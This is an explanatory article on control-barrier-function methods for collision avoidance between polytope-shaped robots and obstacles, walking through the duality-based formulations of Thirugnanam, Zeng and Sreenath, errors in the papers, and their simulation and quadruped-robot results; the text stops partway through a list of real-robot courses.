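# Obstacle avoidance between polytopes with control barrier functions: the work of Thirugnanam, Zeng and Sreenath

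## The problem of steering a robot with corners past obstacles with corners

Obstacle avoidance keeps a moving robot from touching the things around it. Many methods simplify the geometry by enclosing the robot in a circle or a sphere and steering that. In two conference papers of 2022, Akshay Thirugnanam, Jun Zeng and Koushil Sreenath of the University of California, Berkeley, keep the corners by treating the robot and obstacles as polytopes, which are bounded convex shapes with flat faces (in two dimensions, polygons). They look for controllers that can still compute commands many times a second with these shapes.

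The shape used to model a robot can determine whether it gets through a corridor. Thirugnanam, Zeng and Sreenath (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control and Planning for Obstacle Avoidance between Polytopes*, simulated a rectangular robot 15 cm long and 6 cm wide in mazes with corridors 15 cm across. The smallest circle around that rectangle is as wide as the rectangle's diagonal, about 16.2 cm, so a controller that models the robot as this circle has to stop at the entrance. Yet the robot has 4.5 cm to spare on each side when it drives lengthwise down the middle. The same problem arises when parking a car. Zhang, Liniger and Borrelli (2017), in *Optimization-Based Collision Avoidance*, used a car measuring 4.7 by 2 m and a parking space 2.6 m wide, while the smallest circle around that car is 5.1 m across.

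### Shapes and the gap between them

Polytopes are usually described by their faces. Each face lies on a line (in three dimensions, a plane), and the polytope is the set of points on the inner side of all these lines. One linear inequality describes each inner side, and stacking the inequalities gives Az ≤ b, where A has one row per face, b holds the offsets and z is any point of the polytope. The 15 by 6 cm rectangle, centred at the origin with its long side horizontal, consists of the points with z₁ ≤ 7.5, −z₁ ≤ 7.5, z₂ ≤ 3 and −z₂ ≤ 3.

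The robot's faces move and turn with it, so A depends on the robot's angle, and b depends on both its angle and position. The robot's state x consists of its position, angle, speed and any other variables in the equations of motion. The robot is the set of points z with Aᴿ(x)z ≤ bᴿ(x), and a fixed obstacle is the set of points y with Aᴼy ≤ bᴼ. An L shape is not a polytope because it is not convex, but it is the union of two polytopes.

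The minimum distance between robot and obstacle is the length of the shortest line from one to the other. Its square is the answer to a small optimization problem:

h(x) = minimum of ‖y − z‖², subject to Aᴼy ≤ bᴼ and Aᴿ(x)z ≤ bᴿ(x)

This is a quadratic program (QP), which has a quadratic cost and linear constraints. *Geometric problems*, a chapter of Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook *Convex Optimization*, presents it in this form. Squaring the distance makes the cost quadratic without changing which points are closest. If the shapes touch or overlap, h is zero.

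### Control barrier functions

A controller has to turn that number into a limit on what the robot may do. Requiring that the distance never shrink would keep the robot safe, but would also prevent it from approaching anything. In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo showed that it is enough for h not to be falling when it reaches zero. But this condition applies only at the moment of contact, so it gives a controller no guidance before then.

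A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h of the state, positive when the robot is safe, for which some input always satisfies a condition between these two extremes. In the formulation of Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, the condition is

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the obstacle h is large and may fall fast. Close to it h may fall only slowly, and at zero not at all. The simplest choice is α(h) = αh with a constant α > 0. The product h·e^(αt) then has the rate of change (ḣ + αh)·e^(αt), which the condition makes zero or more. So the product never decreases, and h(t) is at least h(0)·e^(−αt). That bound shrinks for ever without reaching zero.

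If a robot drives straight at a wall, with its speed u as the input and its distance from the wall as h, then ḣ = −u and the condition becomes u ≤ αh. With α equal to 1 per second and a desired speed of 1 m/s, the robot can keep its desired speed until it is 1 m from the wall. It can then drive at most 0.5 m/s when it is 0.5 m away, and 0.1 m/s when it is 0.1 m away.

For a general robot the same idea leads to a second QP. Suppose the system is control-affine, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, so that its rate of change is linear in the input u even if it is nonlinear in the state. Then ḣ is linear in u as well, and at any instant the CBF condition cuts the space of inputs in two with a flat boundary. Let k(x) be the input that some other controller, designed only to reach the goal, would like to apply. The CBF-QP chooses u as follows:

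minimize ½‖u − k(x)‖², subject to (∂h/∂x)(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The QP leaves the desired input unchanged if it is safe and otherwise returns the nearest safe input. It has a closed-form solution when there is only one safety condition and the motors have no limits.

The method has two limitations. First, the input has to appear in ḣ. A robot that takes accelerations as commands cannot change its speed instantly, so its input affects only the second derivative of the distance (a relative degree of two), and the plain condition cannot be used to choose that input. Second, real motors have limits. Zeng (2022), in *Challenges of Control Barrier Functions*, points out that these limits can conflict with the safety condition, and then the QP is infeasible, meaning that no input satisfies all its constraints.

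Minimum distance also differs from a textbook CBF in that it is never negative. Ames and colleagues let h go negative outside the safe set, and the CBF condition drives the system back if noise pushes it out. When two shapes overlap, their minimum distance is zero however deep the overlap is, so it doesn't indicate how to separate them.

### Looking ahead in steps

Computers control robots in time steps, and the condition has a version for that. A discrete-time CBF requires

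h(next state) ≥ γ·h(present state), with 0 ≤ γ < 1

so that after k steps h is at least γᵏ times its starting value. With γ = 0.8, at least 80% of h must survive each step. Values near 1 are cautious and make infeasibility more likely; values near 0 let the robot come close quickly.

In the step-by-step version, the next state is generally not linear in the input, and neither is h, so the QP of continuous time becomes a nonlinear program. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017) noted this in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, where they applied the idea to a walking robot. A controller that plans only one step ahead can also deadlock, leaving the robot safe but stuck short of its goal, because every small move towards the goal is forbidden and backing up scores worse than staying put.

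Model predictive control (MPC) is the standard remedy for short-sightedness. At each step the computer plans a sequence of inputs over a horizon of several steps, applies only the first, then plans again from the robot's new position. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath, 2020) adds the CBF condition to such a planner and uses it to make a simulated racing car overtake others. The condition lets a planner with a short horizon respond to obstacles sooner. If a robot covers a metre per step and its planner looks one step ahead, a rule that only forbids hitting the wall has no effect until the last metre. The CBF condition with γ = 0.8 and h as the plain distance begins to slow the robot at 5 metres. Since solving time grows with the horizon, this matters a good deal for a controller that must keep up with a moving machine.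 However, this line of work still treated robots and obstacles as points or spheres.

### Two difficulties with the distance between polytopes

The gap between two circles is the distance between their centres minus the two radii, which is easy to differentiate. There is no such formula for two polytopes, so a computer must solve the QP above again for every position. This is a bigger problem in MPC, where the planner needs h at future positions. Those positions depend on inputs it has not yet chosen, so each trial plan would require solving a series of distance problems inside the main problem.

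The second difficulty is that the derivative of h jumps. When the rectangular robot is parallel to a wall, a slight tilt to the left brings its left front corner nearest to the wall, and a slight tilt to the right brings the right one nearest. Either corner is 7.5 cm along from the robot's centre, so a small tilt in either direction reduces the gap at 7.5 cm per radian. Plotted against the angle, the distance has a sharp peak at zero tilt, where the slope switches from +7.5 to −7.5. A controller that uses the left corner's slope will count any turn that moves this corner away from the wall as extra room, even though the same turn brings the right corner closer. The jump matters in a narrow corridor because a long robot should be parallel to the walls there. The basic theory in Ames and colleagues assumes that h has a continuous derivative, so it does not cover this case. A CBF with such kinks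 is called a nonsmooth CBF.

### Planes that certify a gap

Convex duality offers a way around the first difficulty. If a flat sheet between two separate shapes is thickened on both sides until it touches both, the shapes must be at least as far apart as the resulting slab is thick, whatever the sheet's angle. Let n be the unit vector perpendicular to the sheet, pointing toward the robot. The thickness is the smallest value of n·z over points z in the robot minus the largest value of n·y over points y in the obstacle. When z and y are the closest pair of points, this difference is at most n·(z − y), which cannot exceed ‖z − y‖, the distance between the shapes.

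For example, if two upright squares with 1 m sides have their lower left corners at (0, 0) and (2, 2), their closest points are (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the gap is √2, about 1.41 m. An upright sheet between them can thicken to 1 m, which proves that the gap is at least 1 m. A sheet perpendicular to the line joining the closest points can thicken to 1.41 m, the whole gap, and no other angle allows a thicker slab.

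Minimizing the distance between points on the two shapes has a dual problem, which is to maximize the thickness of a slab between them. Every slab gives a lower bound on the distance. This property is called weak duality, and according to the lecture slides *Duality*, it always holds, even for nonconvex problems. The thickest slab gives the exact distance, which is called strong duality. Strong duality can fail in general, but it holds for two polytopes because the problem is convex and all the constraints are linear. The variables of the dual problem are nonnegative weights, one for each face of each shape, and the weighted faces of the obstacle together determine the slab's direction.

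A lower bound on the distance is enough for safety. The controller does not need the exact distance at a future position if it can find a plane that proves the distance is large enough. It can search for the plane and the input together in one optimization, with explicit formulas replacing the inner problem. A badly placed plane underestimates the distance and makes the robot overly cautious, but it cannot lead the controller to treat a collision as safe. Because the best plane gives the exact distance, the search does not rule out any motion that the true shapes allow.

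### Methods before 2022

Earlier work commonly avoided the problem by rounding the shapes. Thirugnanam and colleagues list work that models robots and obstacles as points, lines, paraboloids, ellipsoids and spheres, all of which have distance formulas that an optimizer can differentiate. The extra space that rounding adds around a shape hardly matters in the open, but in a tight passage it causes deadlock, as with the disc at the corridor entrance.

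Mixed-integer programming keeps the polytope's flat faces. A point is outside a polytope if it lies on the outer side of at least one face, and an integer variable can record which one. This works well when the robot's dynamics are linear. With the nonlinear dynamics of a car, the problem has both integer variables and nonlinear constraints, and solving it takes too long for real-time control.

Zhang and colleagues had already used duality. They added the dual weights to the variables of a trajectory optimization, which let them replace the condition that the shapes do not intersect with exactly equivalent smooth constraints. Their planner found a path from all 84 starting positions in both of their parking tasks, with a mean solving time of 0.60 s for reverse parking and 0.87 s for parallel parking on a 2013 laptop. A version built on signed distance, which counts overlap as negative and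 can therefore minimize it when a collision is unavoidable, took 1.03 s and 1.67 s respectively. Planning for a quadcopter that had to pass under one wall and through a window in another took 15 s on average and 48 s at worst, with horizons of 100 to 129 steps. They modelled the quadcopter as a sphere for this task. All these times exclude the separate search algorithm that supplied a rough initial path.

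Zhang and colleagues call this real-time planning, while Thirugnanam and colleagues call it an offline method that needs long horizons. Each description fits a different task. A second is fast enough for planning a complete parking manoeuvre, but too slow for a controller that corrects its course ten or more times a second.

The 2022 Berkeley papers move the dual weights from the plain distance constraint into the CBF condition. *A Duality-Based Approach for Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance between Polytopes*, from the American Control Conference (ACC), does this in continuous time for control-affine systems, solving one QP at each instant. *Safety-Critical Control and Planning for Obstacle Avoidance between Polytopes*, from the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), does it in discrete time, inside MPC, for general nonlinear dynamics. *Navigating Polytopes with Safety* (2025)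 presents the continuous-time work as an extension of the discrete-time work, but the ICRA paper cites the ACC paper as earlier work. The continuous-time case is harder to justify because its condition limits how fast the gap may close, and a plane that proves the gap is large now does not by itself prove anything about how fast it is closing.

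## What is proved: two ways to turn distance into a constraint

In continuous time, the controller needs a bound on ḣ, the rate at which the squared distance changes. The ACC paper, which also circulated as *Duality-based Convex Optimization for Real-time Obstacle Avoidance between Polytopes* (2021), gets this bound by differentiating the dual problem. Zeng reprints the derivation in full.

### The dual of the squared distance

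Take any point z of the robot and any point y of the obstacle, and give every face a weight of zero or more. Inside the shapes, Aᴿz − bᴿ and Aᴼy − bᴼ have no positive entries, so adding them to the squared distance with these weights can only lower it:

‖z − y‖² + λᴿ(Aᴿz − bᴿ) + λᴼ(Aᴼy − bᴼ) ≤ ‖z − y‖²

Here λᴿ and λᴼ are row vectors of weights. Now let z and y range over all of space and minimize the left side. Whatever the weights, the result cannot exceed h. At the minimum the derivatives vanish, which gives λᴿAᴿ = −2(z − y)ᵀ and λᴼAᴼ = 2(z − y)ᵀ, so the weighted faces of the two shapes cancel. Substituting this back leaves a formula in the weights alone, and by strong duality the best weights recover h exactly:

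h(x) = maximum of −¼‖λᴿAᴿ‖² − λᴿbᴿ − λᴼbᴼ, subject to λᴿAᴿ + λᴼAᴼ = 0, λᴿ ≥ 0 and λᴼ ≥ 0

In a one-dimensional example, the robot occupies the interval from x − 1 to x + 1 and the obstacle the interval from 4 to 6, in metres. At x = 0 the gap is 3 m and h is 9. Only the two ends that face each other have nonzero weights, and these weights must be equal so that they cancel. With weights of 6 the dual value is −9 − 6 + 24 = 9, which equals h. Weights of 4 give −4 − 4 + 16 = 8, a valid but looser lower bound.

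The weight of 6 comes from the relation λᴿAᴿ = −2(z − y)ᵀ in the appendix of Zeng's paper, with z − y = −3. Equation (11) of the same paper instead gives 2λᴿAᴿ = (z − y)ᵀ, which would make the weight −1.5, a value the dual does not allow.

### From the distance to its rate of change

Differentiating the original minimization gives an upper bound on ḣ, but the safety condition needs a lower bound. Suppose the robot drives at the obstacle at 5 m/s, so that ḣ is −2 × 3 × 5 = −30. A point at the robot's front end can move forward at any speed up to 5 m/s and still belong to the robot, since a slower point moves back into the robot's interior. The optimization can therefore set this point's speed to zero. The distance between the chosen points then stays constant, and the safety condition appears to hold while the robot is about to crash.

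The closest points can also jump from one corner to another when two faces are parallel, so their velocities may not exist. The vector between the closest points is still unique.

The dual is a maximization, so its feasible solutions err on the safe side. Fix the weights at their present best values, treat their rates of change λ̇ as unknowns, and differentiate both the cost and the constraints. For a fixed obstacle the result is a linear program, meaning that both its cost and its constraints are linear:

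ḣ = maximum of −½λᴿAᴿ(λ̇ᴿAᴿ + λᴿȦᴿ)ᵀ − λ̇ᴿbᴿ − λᴿḃᴿ − λ̇ᴼbᴼ

subject to λ̇ᴿAᴿ + λᴿȦᴿ + λ̇ᴼAᴼ = 0, and a rate of zero or more for every weight that is now zero

The rates at which the best weights change are feasible, so this maximum is at least ḣ. Weights that follow any feasible rates for a short time remain feasible. Their dual value starts equal to h and can never exceed h afterwards, so it cannot rise faster than h does. Any feasible rates therefore give a lower bound on ḣ, so the maximum is also at most ḣ and the two are equal.

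In the example, suppose the input is the robot's velocity, ẋ = u. If the two active weights change at the same rate, the terms containing that rate cancel, leaving the true ḣ, −6u. Giving the robot's rear end a weight that grows at rate r lowers the bound to −6u − 2r. With α(h) = h and no margins, the safety condition is −6u ≥ −9, so the robot may drive at up to 1.5 m/s. The same α applied to the plain distance would allow 3 m/s. Squaring makes the condition twice as strict because d² changes 2d times as fast as d but is only d times as large.

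The linear program also handles the kink described in the previous section. Suppose the 15 by 6 cm robot lies parallel to a long wall at a gap of d centimetres, so its short end faces have zero weight. If it turns at ω radians per second, the weighted faces can cancel only if the weight of one end face, which depends on the direction of the turn, grows at a rate of 2d|ω|. Each unit of that growth rate lowers ḣ by 7.5, half the robot's length, so the program gives ḣ = −15d|ω| for a turn in either direction. The controller can no longer count a turn as creating extra room just because one corner is moving away from the wall.

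### The controller and its margins

At each instant the controller solves the distance problem for h and the present weights, then puts those numbers into a QP whose unknowns are the input u and the rates:

minimize ‖u − k(x)‖² over u, λ̇ᴿ and λ̇ᴼ, subject to

- the lower bound on ḣ being at least −α(h − ε₁²)
- the cancellation condition on the rates
- a rate of zero or more for every weight below ε₂
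- no rate exceeding a large constant M in size
- u staying within the motors' limits

The input u enters through Ȧᴿ and ḃᴿ, which are linear in u when the dynamics are control-affine. Since the current weights are fixed, the problem stays convex even if the robot's dynamics are nonlinear in its state.

Because the distance is squared, ḣ = −2(3 − x)u is zero for every u at the moment of contact in the example. Without a margin, the condition there would be 0 ≥ 0, which would allow full speed into the obstacle. The margin ε₁ prevents this by moving the boundary to a gap of ε₁, where ḣ is −2ε₁u and the condition allows only u ≤ 0.

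ε₂ matters near kinks. When the rectangle is very slightly tilted, the end face next to its nearest corner has a small positive weight. Without ε₂ this weight could fall, and turning back towards parallel would count as a pure gain. Once the robot is parallel, the same turn suddenly counts as a loss. ε₂ stops small weights from falling, so the controller takes both corners into account slightly early. This costs a little freedom of movement.

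### Theorem 1 and what it assumes

By Theorem 1 of the ACC paper, the robot stays safe under this controller if it starts safe and if, for some locally Lipschitz α (one whose slope stays bounded on any finite range), the QP has a solution at every safe state. With the margin, starting safe means starting with h above ε₁², and h then stays above it.

Most of the proof deals with jumps in the input computed by the QP as the robot moves. At a jump, the equations of motion may have no solution in the ordinary sense, so the proof uses Filippov solutions, in which the robot may follow any average of the inputs on either side. An average of inputs permitted at a state is also permitted there, because the inputs that the QP permits at any state form a convex set. Without convexity, two inputs could each be safe while their average is not, for instance when one steers left around a post and the other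 steers right. The proof also needs the limit of permitted inputs to be permitted at the limiting state, which it shows using ε₂ and M.

The safety proof does not depend on the cost function. Zeng points out that a solver that runs out of time can therefore return any feasible answer, even a poor one, and the system will still be safe.

Several assumptions limit which robots the theorem covers. The dynamics must be control-affine, and the input must affect ḣ directly, which rules out robots that take accelerations as commands. The shapes need nonempty interiors, and in d dimensions at most d faces may meet at a corner. A square pyramid is excluded because four faces meet at its tip, but it can be cut into tetrahedra. The closest faces and corners must also not switch infinitely fast. Inertia and a finite control rate make such switching unlikely in practice. *Control Barrier Functions for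 Collision Avoidance Between Strongly Convex Regions* (2023) later treated curved shapes, whose closest points vary more smoothly.

The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the QP has a solution at every safe state. The theorem does not prove this, so it has to be checked for each robot. In the ACC paper's example, an L-shaped sofa in a corridor, the inputs are the sofa's speed and turning rate, and standing still makes ḣ zero, which always satisfies the condition. Standing still also works with several obstacles, where each pair of polytopes has its own weights and condition but all pairs share one u. A robot that can't stop at once doesn't have this option. A fixed-wing aircraft, for example, has to keep flying forward, so it may reach a state where the gap is still positive but every available input closes it too fast. Later comparisons did run into infeasible QPs.

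### Discrete time: a lower bound above an upper bound

The ICRA paper works with distances at successive steps, so it needs no derivatives. Its dual is easiest to follow with the plain distance d, where h = d². Let n = λᴼAᴼ have length at most 1, and let λᴿAᴿ = −n. Then for any z in the robot and y in the obstacle,

‖z − y‖ ≥ n·(z − y) = −λᴿAᴿz − λᴼAᴼy ≥ −λᴿbᴿ − λᴼbᴼ

The last expression is the thickness of the slab from the previous section, scaled down if the length of n is less than 1. In the one-dimensional example, weights of 1 give −1 + 4 = 3, the gap in metres.

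For a plan that looks one step ahead this is enough, because the controller can compute the present distance before it starts. Further along the plan neither distance is known in advance, since both depend on inputs still to be chosen. Thirugnanam and colleagues therefore bound the two distances from opposite sides. Weights give a lower bound on the later distance, and any pair of points in the two shapes gives an upper bound on the earlier one:

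d(next) ≥ −λᴿbᴿ(next) − λᴼbᴼ ≥ γ‖z − y‖ ≥ γd(present)

The outer inequalities always hold, and the controller enforces the middle one. With γ = 0.8 and a gap of 3 m, the next gap must be at least 2.4 m, so the robot may advance up to 0.6 m. If it advances the full 0.6 m, weights of 1 give a lower bound on the gap of exactly 2.4 m, which satisfies the constraint. Weights of 0.9 would give a bound of only 2.16 m and violate it, but the optimization can choose weights of 1.

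With this constraint at every step, the MPC problem is:

minimize the cost of leaving the reference path, of the inputs and of changes in them, plus the sum of p(ωₖ − 1)²

subject to, for each step k,

- xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), with states and inputs within their limits
- −λᴿₖ₊₁bᴿ(xₖ₊₁) − λᴼₖ₊₁bᴼ ≥ ωₖγ‖zₖ − yₖ‖
- zₖ in the robot at xₖ, and yₖ in the obstacle
- nonnegative weights that cancel at xₖ₊₁, with λᴼₖ₊₁Aᴼ no longer than 1

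The relaxation variable ωₖ ≥ 0 can loosen the safety condition, with a penalty set by p. The safety conditions may cover fewer steps than the plan. The published version places the points zₖ in the robot at step k + 1 instead of step k. This must be a mistake, because both sides of the safety condition would then refer to the same distance, and a distance is always at least γ times itself.

A version that takes less computation compares every future distance with the present one, requiring d after k steps to be at least about γᵏ times d now. The present distance is a known number, so the extra points disappear from the problem. Thirugnanam and colleagues write that this changes neither feasibility nor safety. It does allow more plans, however. With γ = 0.8, a plan that opens a 3 m gap to 5 m and then closes it to 2 m satisfies this version, which requires 1.92 m after two steps, but not the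 step-by-step version, which requires 4 m. Both versions put the same condition on the next step.

The dynamics f can be any continuous function here, and the input may take several steps to affect the distance as long as the safety horizon is longer than that delay. So, unlike the continuous-time method, this one can handle robots that take accelerations as commands. But the problem is no longer convex, even for a robot with simple dynamics, because the unknown weights multiply Aᴿ and bᴿ at future states that are also unknown. A solver may therefore stop at a poor local solution or find none. In the simulations, the solver took tens of milliseconds, starting from the guess that the robot brakes in a straight line.

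### A mismatch between two distances

The ICRA paper defines h as the squared distance but sets it equal to the dual of the plain distance. In the example, that would mean 3 = 9. The mismatch appears in both the preprint and the published version.

Taken literally, the printed constraint requires d(next) ≥ γd(present)². When the rectangular robot drives down the middle of its corridor, the gap is 0.045 m. With γ = 0.8, the next gap should be at least 0.036 m, but the printed constraint requires only 0.0016 m. At a gap of 3 m it requires 7.2 m, so the robot would have to retreat. When ω is 1, the constraint still prevents a positive gap from falling to zero in one step. But it loses the gradual slowing that the CBF condition is meant to provide, and its behaviour depends on the unit of length.

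The slip is easy to repair, either by using the plain distance on both sides, as above, or by keeping the squared distance and using the dual with the −¼ term. The software may well have used the plain distance, since Thirugnanam and colleagues describe computing the present h by solving the printed dual, which returns that distance. A later paper from the same group, on a four-legged robot, also suggests this. *Walking in Narrow Spaces* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2022) also defines d as the squared distance and prints the two duals as having the same value. Yet it converts weights from one dual to the other by dividing by 2d, which turns 6 into the correct 1 only if d is 3. It also subtracts a margin of 0.06 m from d, which makes sense only if d is a length. The slip therefore looks like an error of notation repeated from one paper to the next, though this is indirect evidence about what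 the maze simulations ran.

### When the safety condition can give way

The relaxation variable ω is a more serious concern. A γ near 1 can require more braking than the motors can deliver, and Thirugnanam and colleagues call ω essential for keeping the problem feasible in such cases. But if ω falls to 0, the right side of the safety condition becomes 0. Setting all the weights to zero makes the left side 0 as well, so the condition holds wherever the robot is, including inside an obstacle.

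This follows from using minimum distance, which is never negative. The formula for the gap between two circles goes negative when they overlap, so using it as h would make the condition forbid a collision even with ω = 0. Between polytopes, only the penalty p(ω − 1)² discourages a collision, and it is at most p for ω between 0 and 1. A plan that goes through a wall therefore incurs a finite penalty, and the optimization will choose it if the shortcut reduces the rest of the objective by more than that. The step-by-step version incurs the penalty only once, because after the plan has reached d = 0, the next condition is satisfied automatically and ω can return to 1. The version that needs less computation is safer in this respect, since every step spent in collision adds its own penalty.

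Thirugnanam and colleagues recommend a large p for this reason, but even a large penalty is not a guarantee. Liao and colleagues change the constraint to require that λᴼAᴼ have length exactly 1. The weights then cannot all be zero, and the bound becomes the signed distance, so the condition pushes the robot back out of an overlap. The new constraint is not convex, but the problem was already nonconvex without it.

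Without ω, the guarantee would depend on the MPC problem having a solution at every step, which the ICRA paper does not prove. The paper recommends a safety horizon long enough for the robot to stop within it, on the grounds that the controller will keep the robot safe if some safe trajectory can stop it. This is given as tuning advice, without a proof.

The guarantee also covers only the sampling instants. If the robot in the one-dimensional example moved from x = 0 to x = 10 in a single step, it would pass through the obstacle and still satisfy the condition, because the gap would be 3 m both before and after. Real steps are far too short for that, but a corner can still clip an obstacle between two samples while the robot turns. The maze simulations approximate the motion within each step by extrapolating in a straight line from its start (the forward Euler method), so the distances in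 the plan are those of the approximate model.

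## What simulations and robot experiments showed

Both 2022 papers tested their controllers only in simulation. The controllers received the exact shape and position of everything around them, so these runs tested the algorithms and their tuning without the errors that cameras and motors introduce. The robot evidence comes from a later paper, in which Liao and colleagues put the discrete-time constraints into the walking controller of a four-legged robot.

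### A sofa in a corridor

In the ACC paper's example, a robot shaped like a corner sofa turns through a corridor 1 m wide. Its two arms are each 1 m long and 0.1 m thick, and their tips are about 1.4 m apart, so a circle around the robot would not fit into the corridor. The robot can drive at up to 0.3 m/s and rotate at up to 0.2 rad/s.

The robot's distance from the walls stayed above the 1.5 cm margin throughout. Theorem 1 guarantees this for a robot that can stand still, but it assumes that the controller reacts continuously. In the simulation, the robot kept the margin even though the controller updated only at discrete time steps.

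One distance QP took about 1.07 ms to solve and the control QP about 14.5 ms. A full cycle took about 21.1 ms, and the slowest took 41.6 ms. The 50 Hz control rate claimed in the paper allows 20 ms per cycle. A typical cycle therefore runs at about 47 Hz, slightly below the claimed rate, and the slowest takes more than two 20 ms periods.

The shortfall is minor for this robot, because at full speed the sofa moves only 6 mm in 21.1 ms. In 41.6 ms, however, it moves 12 mm, which is most of the margin. A faster robot would need a faster solver or more room.

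The group's later continuous-time work has much shorter solving times. In *Control Barrier Functions for Collision Avoidance Between Strongly Convex Regions*, a simulated quadrotor with a curved outline flies down a corridor past seven obstacles. Updating its distances to the obstacles and the four walls took 0.07 ms on average, and solving the control QP took 0.15 ms.

### Four shapes in two mazes

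The ICRA paper's robots are harder to control because they drive like cars. Thirugnanam and colleagues used the kinematic bicycle model, whose inputs are acceleration (up to 1 m/s² either way) and steering angle (up to 0.5 rad). With a wheelbase of 10 cm, the rear axle's minimum turning radius is about 18 cm, more than the 15 cm width of the corridors.

A standard search algorithm, A*, first finds a path through the maze on a grid. It checks for collisions only at the grid points, uses a safety margin smaller than at least one of the robot's dimensions, and doesn't account for how the robot steers, so the path is only a rough guide. The predictive controller follows this path while planning 11 steps ahead, with safety constraints on the first 6 steps and a decay rate of 0.8. It includes only obstacles within a radius calculated from the robot's speed, planning horizon and braking ability.

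At each step the solver starts from a plan in which the robot brakes as hard as it can with its wheels straight, then stays put. It gets an initial guess for the dual weights from the current distance problem and uses that guess at every step of the plan.

All four shapes got through both mazes, and in some runs the robot reversed to escape a deadlock. The solving times below are from a laptop-class 2.7 GHz processor.

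| Robot | Size | Maze 1, median (worst) | Maze 2, median (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | longest side 13.3 cm | 51 ms (149 ms) | 33 ms (121 ms) |
| Rectangle | 15 × 6 cm | 49 ms (185 ms) | 29 ms (122 ms) |
| Pentagon | 16 × 10 cm | 71 ms (272 ms) | 30 ms (150 ms) |
| L shape | arms 11.4 × 3 cm | 85 ms (215 ms) | 29 ms (233 ms) |

The L shape consists of two polytopes, so each obstacle adds two sets of constraints. This may explain why the L shape was the slowest in the first maze, but in the second maze its median was no higher than the rectangle's. The layout of the maze seems to matter at least as much as the robot's shape.

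The triangle is a weaker test than the other shapes. According to the ICRA paper, every robot has at least one dimension larger than the corridor width, but the triangle's longest side is 13.3 cm, so it fits into a 15 cm corridor at any angle. The other three shapes fit only at certain angles. The L shape, for instance, measures nearly 18 cm from tip to tip.

Eight successful runs show that the method can solve these mazes, but not how reliably. Thirugnanam and colleagues don't report success rates over repeated trials with different starting positions, or how far the relaxation variable ω loosened the safety condition during the runs. The outcome also depends on tuning. A heavier penalty on ending the plan far from the reference helps the robot escape deadlocks, but it can also make it drive faster and less safely.

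An outside group, Gonzalez-Garcia, Dirckx and colleagues (2026), used the ICRA method as a benchmark in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions*, testing it in 100 randomly generated environments with up to ten obstacles. In each environment, a simulated rectangular robot had to drive between four pairs of start and goal positions, and it reached every goal without a collision. The controller looked 30 steps ahead, applied safety constraints to 20 of those steps, and used the version of the constraints that compares each future distance with the present one. These trials are much better evidence of reliability than the eight maze runs, although they cover only one robot shape.

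### What "real time" means

A controller runs in real time if it finishes each calculation before the robot needs the next command. The ICRA paper calls its solving times sufficiently fast but doesn't set a deadline to judge them by. If the robot needed ten commands a second, every median in the table would meet the 100 ms deadline and every worst case would miss it. The worst solves took 2.5 to 8 times as long as the median. If a solve overruns, the robot has to keep following an older command.

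Simulations can hide this problem by pausing while the solver works. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), on a robot that balances on a ball, includes an extreme case. The robot needs a new command every 20 ms, but one of the controllers tested has a median solving time of 108 to 150 ms. The simulation waits for each command, which would arrive late on a real robot.

The number of obstacles also affects whether the method can run in real time. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues timed the ICRA method on a Jetson Orin, a small computer designed for use on robots. The median solving time met their 100 ms deadline with up to four obstacles but exceeded it with five or more. Their planning horizon was nearly three times as long as the one in the mazes, so a shorter horizon might allow more obstacles.

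### The walking controller

Liao and colleagues used the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot about 0.3 m wide and 0.6 m long. A predictive controller plans its walking one second ahead, in time steps of about 15 ms. The state has 24 variables: the robot's momentum, the position and orientation of its body, and the angles of its 12 joints. The inputs are the forces at the four feet and the speeds of the joints. Constraints keep the standing feet in place and limit the forces on them to prevent slipping. A second, faster controller turns the plan into motor torques.

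The obstacle constraints go directly into the walking plan, with the dual weights as extra inputs. The controller treats the robot as a 0.32 by 0.6 m rectangle on the ground and considers the four nearest obstacles within a 1 m box.

The constraints compare each future distance with the present distance d, using two margins. After k steps, the distance must be at least about

0.98ᵏ × (d − 6 cm) + 3 cm

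with the bracket set to zero if d is less than 6 cm. In the middle of a corridor 0.5 m wide, the robot has 9 cm on each side. The constraint then requires about 6 cm at the next step and just under 4 cm a second later. The 3 cm term is the clearance the robot should always keep. Subtracting 6 cm makes the controller less cautious, so that it doesn't take a long detour or stop well short of an obstacle.

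These limits are less strict than they look in the group's published code, HybridRobotics' *quadruped_nmpc_dcbf_duality*. The code handles the inequalities with a relaxed-barrier method, which replaces a constraint with a penalty that rises steeply near the limit but stays finite beyond it. A plan can therefore break the safety condition and incur a penalty, much as it can with ω in the ICRA paper.

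### Trials in a physics simulator

Before using the real robot, Liao and colleagues compared four controllers in Gazebo, a physics simulator. Two modelled the robot and a square obstacle as circles, and two modelled them as polytopes. In each pair, one controller had the CBF condition and the other only forbade contact. The polytope controllers took shorter detours. The CBF controllers reacted earlier and followed smoother paths, whereas the others turned sharply when they were already close to the obstacle. The comparison involved a single obstacle and relied on pictures of the paths.

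They then compared a controller that used polytopes with one that used spheres, in trials with random start and goal positions on two maps. Both controllers used the CBF condition, so the trials test the choice of shape, not whether the condition helps.

On the first map, the polytope controller completed 38 of 48 trials and the sphere controller completed 24. Their average travel times were 8.4 s and 13.5 s, respectively. These averages probably cover only completed trials, since the sphere controller has no reported time on the second map, where it completed none. If so, the two averages cover different sets of trials, and the difference in speed is less certain than the difference in completions.

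The second map had a long, narrow corridor. The sphere controller got stuck at the entrance in all 16 trials, while the polytope controller completed 15. Liao and colleagues give the polytope controller's failure rate as 8.3%, but one failure in 16 is 6.3%, so one of the two figures must be wrong. Either way, the polytope controller did far better on this map.

With the polytope controller, the robot still collided or got stuck in about one in five trials on the first map. Liao and colleagues attribute some of these failures to the global planner, which does not account for the robot's shape and can choose a route the robot does not fit through. They do not say how many of the failures were collisions, the most important figure for a safety method.

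### Trials on the real robot

The real A1 walked through four courses and back:

- a straight corridor with a minimum clearance of 0.5 m
- an L-shaped corridor with a minimum clearance of 0.6 m
- a V-shaped corridor between four obstacles
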